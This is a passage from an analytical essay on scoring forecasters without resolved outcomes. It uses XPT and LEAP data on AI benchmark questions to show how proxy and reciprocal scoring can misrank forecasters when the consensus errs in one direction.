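| 70% | 18 | 18 | 5 |

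Distance from the median ranks the forecasters perfectly by accuracy if the score is 52%, but if it is 75%, the person furthest from the median is by far the most accurate. The outlier's forecast beats the median for any score above 61%, the midpoint between the two.

Over many questions, even a large shared error doesn't distort the ranking if it goes in both directions equally often. Suppose the consensus is 20 points too low on half of the questions and 20 points too high on the other half, and an outlier always answers 10 points above it. The outlier misses by 10 points on half of the questions and by 30 on the rest. Its average squared error is 500, compared with 400 for the consensus, so doubting the outlier is correct. If the consensus is instead 20 points too low every time, the outlier's average squared error is only 100.

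Proxy scoring therefore requires a crowd whose forecasts aren't consistently too high or too low, and reciprocal scoring requires the same of the other team's median. Kurvers and colleagues' method for yes-or-no decisions requires that the other people are usually right. AI questions fit these conditions poorly, because one unexpected jump in capability can make the consensus too low on many of them at once.

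Proxy scoring would have failed in this way on the XPT's four AI questions. As a simple test, we can treat the superforecasters and the experts as a crowd of two and use the extremized mean of their probabilities as the proxy.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 3.2% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.6% |
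| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters were closer to the proxy on all four questions, so proxy scoring would have ranked them first each time. But the experts had the better Brier score on every question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a LEAP survey from November and December 2025, which included a question about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the question can't resolve below that. If 33% were the final figure for 2026, anyone who had answered between 14% and 52% would have been closer than the median expert. A forecast of 50% would have been more accurate than the consensus despite being 36 points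 away from it.

The percentages make the surprise look larger than it was. According to a reader's comment on the post, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one, but together they had solved three.

These results don't show that people who forecast fast progress are better forecasters. When an outcome is well above the consensus, people who gave high forecasts score well, whether they had insight or just tend to forecast high. On the XPT's two climate questions, the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts and were closer both times. A fair test would identify the high forecasters on one set of questions and score them on a second set whose outcomes don't depend on the same surprise.

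### Whether accurate forecasters see the long term differently

Another way to decide whom to believe about the long term is to check whose short-term forecasts were more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

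With 169 participants, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been statistically significant, so a strong link between measured accuracy and views on risk would have shown up. But 38 questions, many of them not about AI, measure skill imperfectly, which makes any real link look weaker. If people who disagreed about 2100 gave the same answers about 2024, the outcomes couldn't show which of them forecast better. The result gives little reason to trust either side more, and it doesn't show that skill is irrelevant.

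By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that participants strongly concerned about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

People who assume that others think as they do could produce this pattern without knowing more about the risk. Suppose the median forecast is 1% and two forecasters each expect others to share their belief. The one who believes 1% will predict the median exactly, while the one who believes 20% will miss it by 19 points. The forecaster with the low estimate would then get a better reciprocal score because that estimate is common, even though neither low nor high forecasters have a better record on real outcomes.

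LEAP may eventually provide a better comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like the one about LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The superforecasters' Brier score will be better by only 0.008 if he hasn't, while the experts' will be better by 0.15 if he has.
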